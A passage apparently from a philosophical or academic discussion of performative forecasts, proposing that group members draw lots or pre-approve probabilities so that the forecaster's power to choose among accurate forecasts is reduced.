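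A defender of accuracy can accept this and let someone else choose among the accurate forecasts. In the single group, members could draw lots to decide which two will cooperate, and the forecaster would only announce the result. This would also reduce the forecaster's power, and *Performative Power in Science* treats the concentration of that power as a problem in itself. In the chain, members could approve the probabilities for private recommendations before the first round, but the forecaster would still have to draw the plans and keep them secret.
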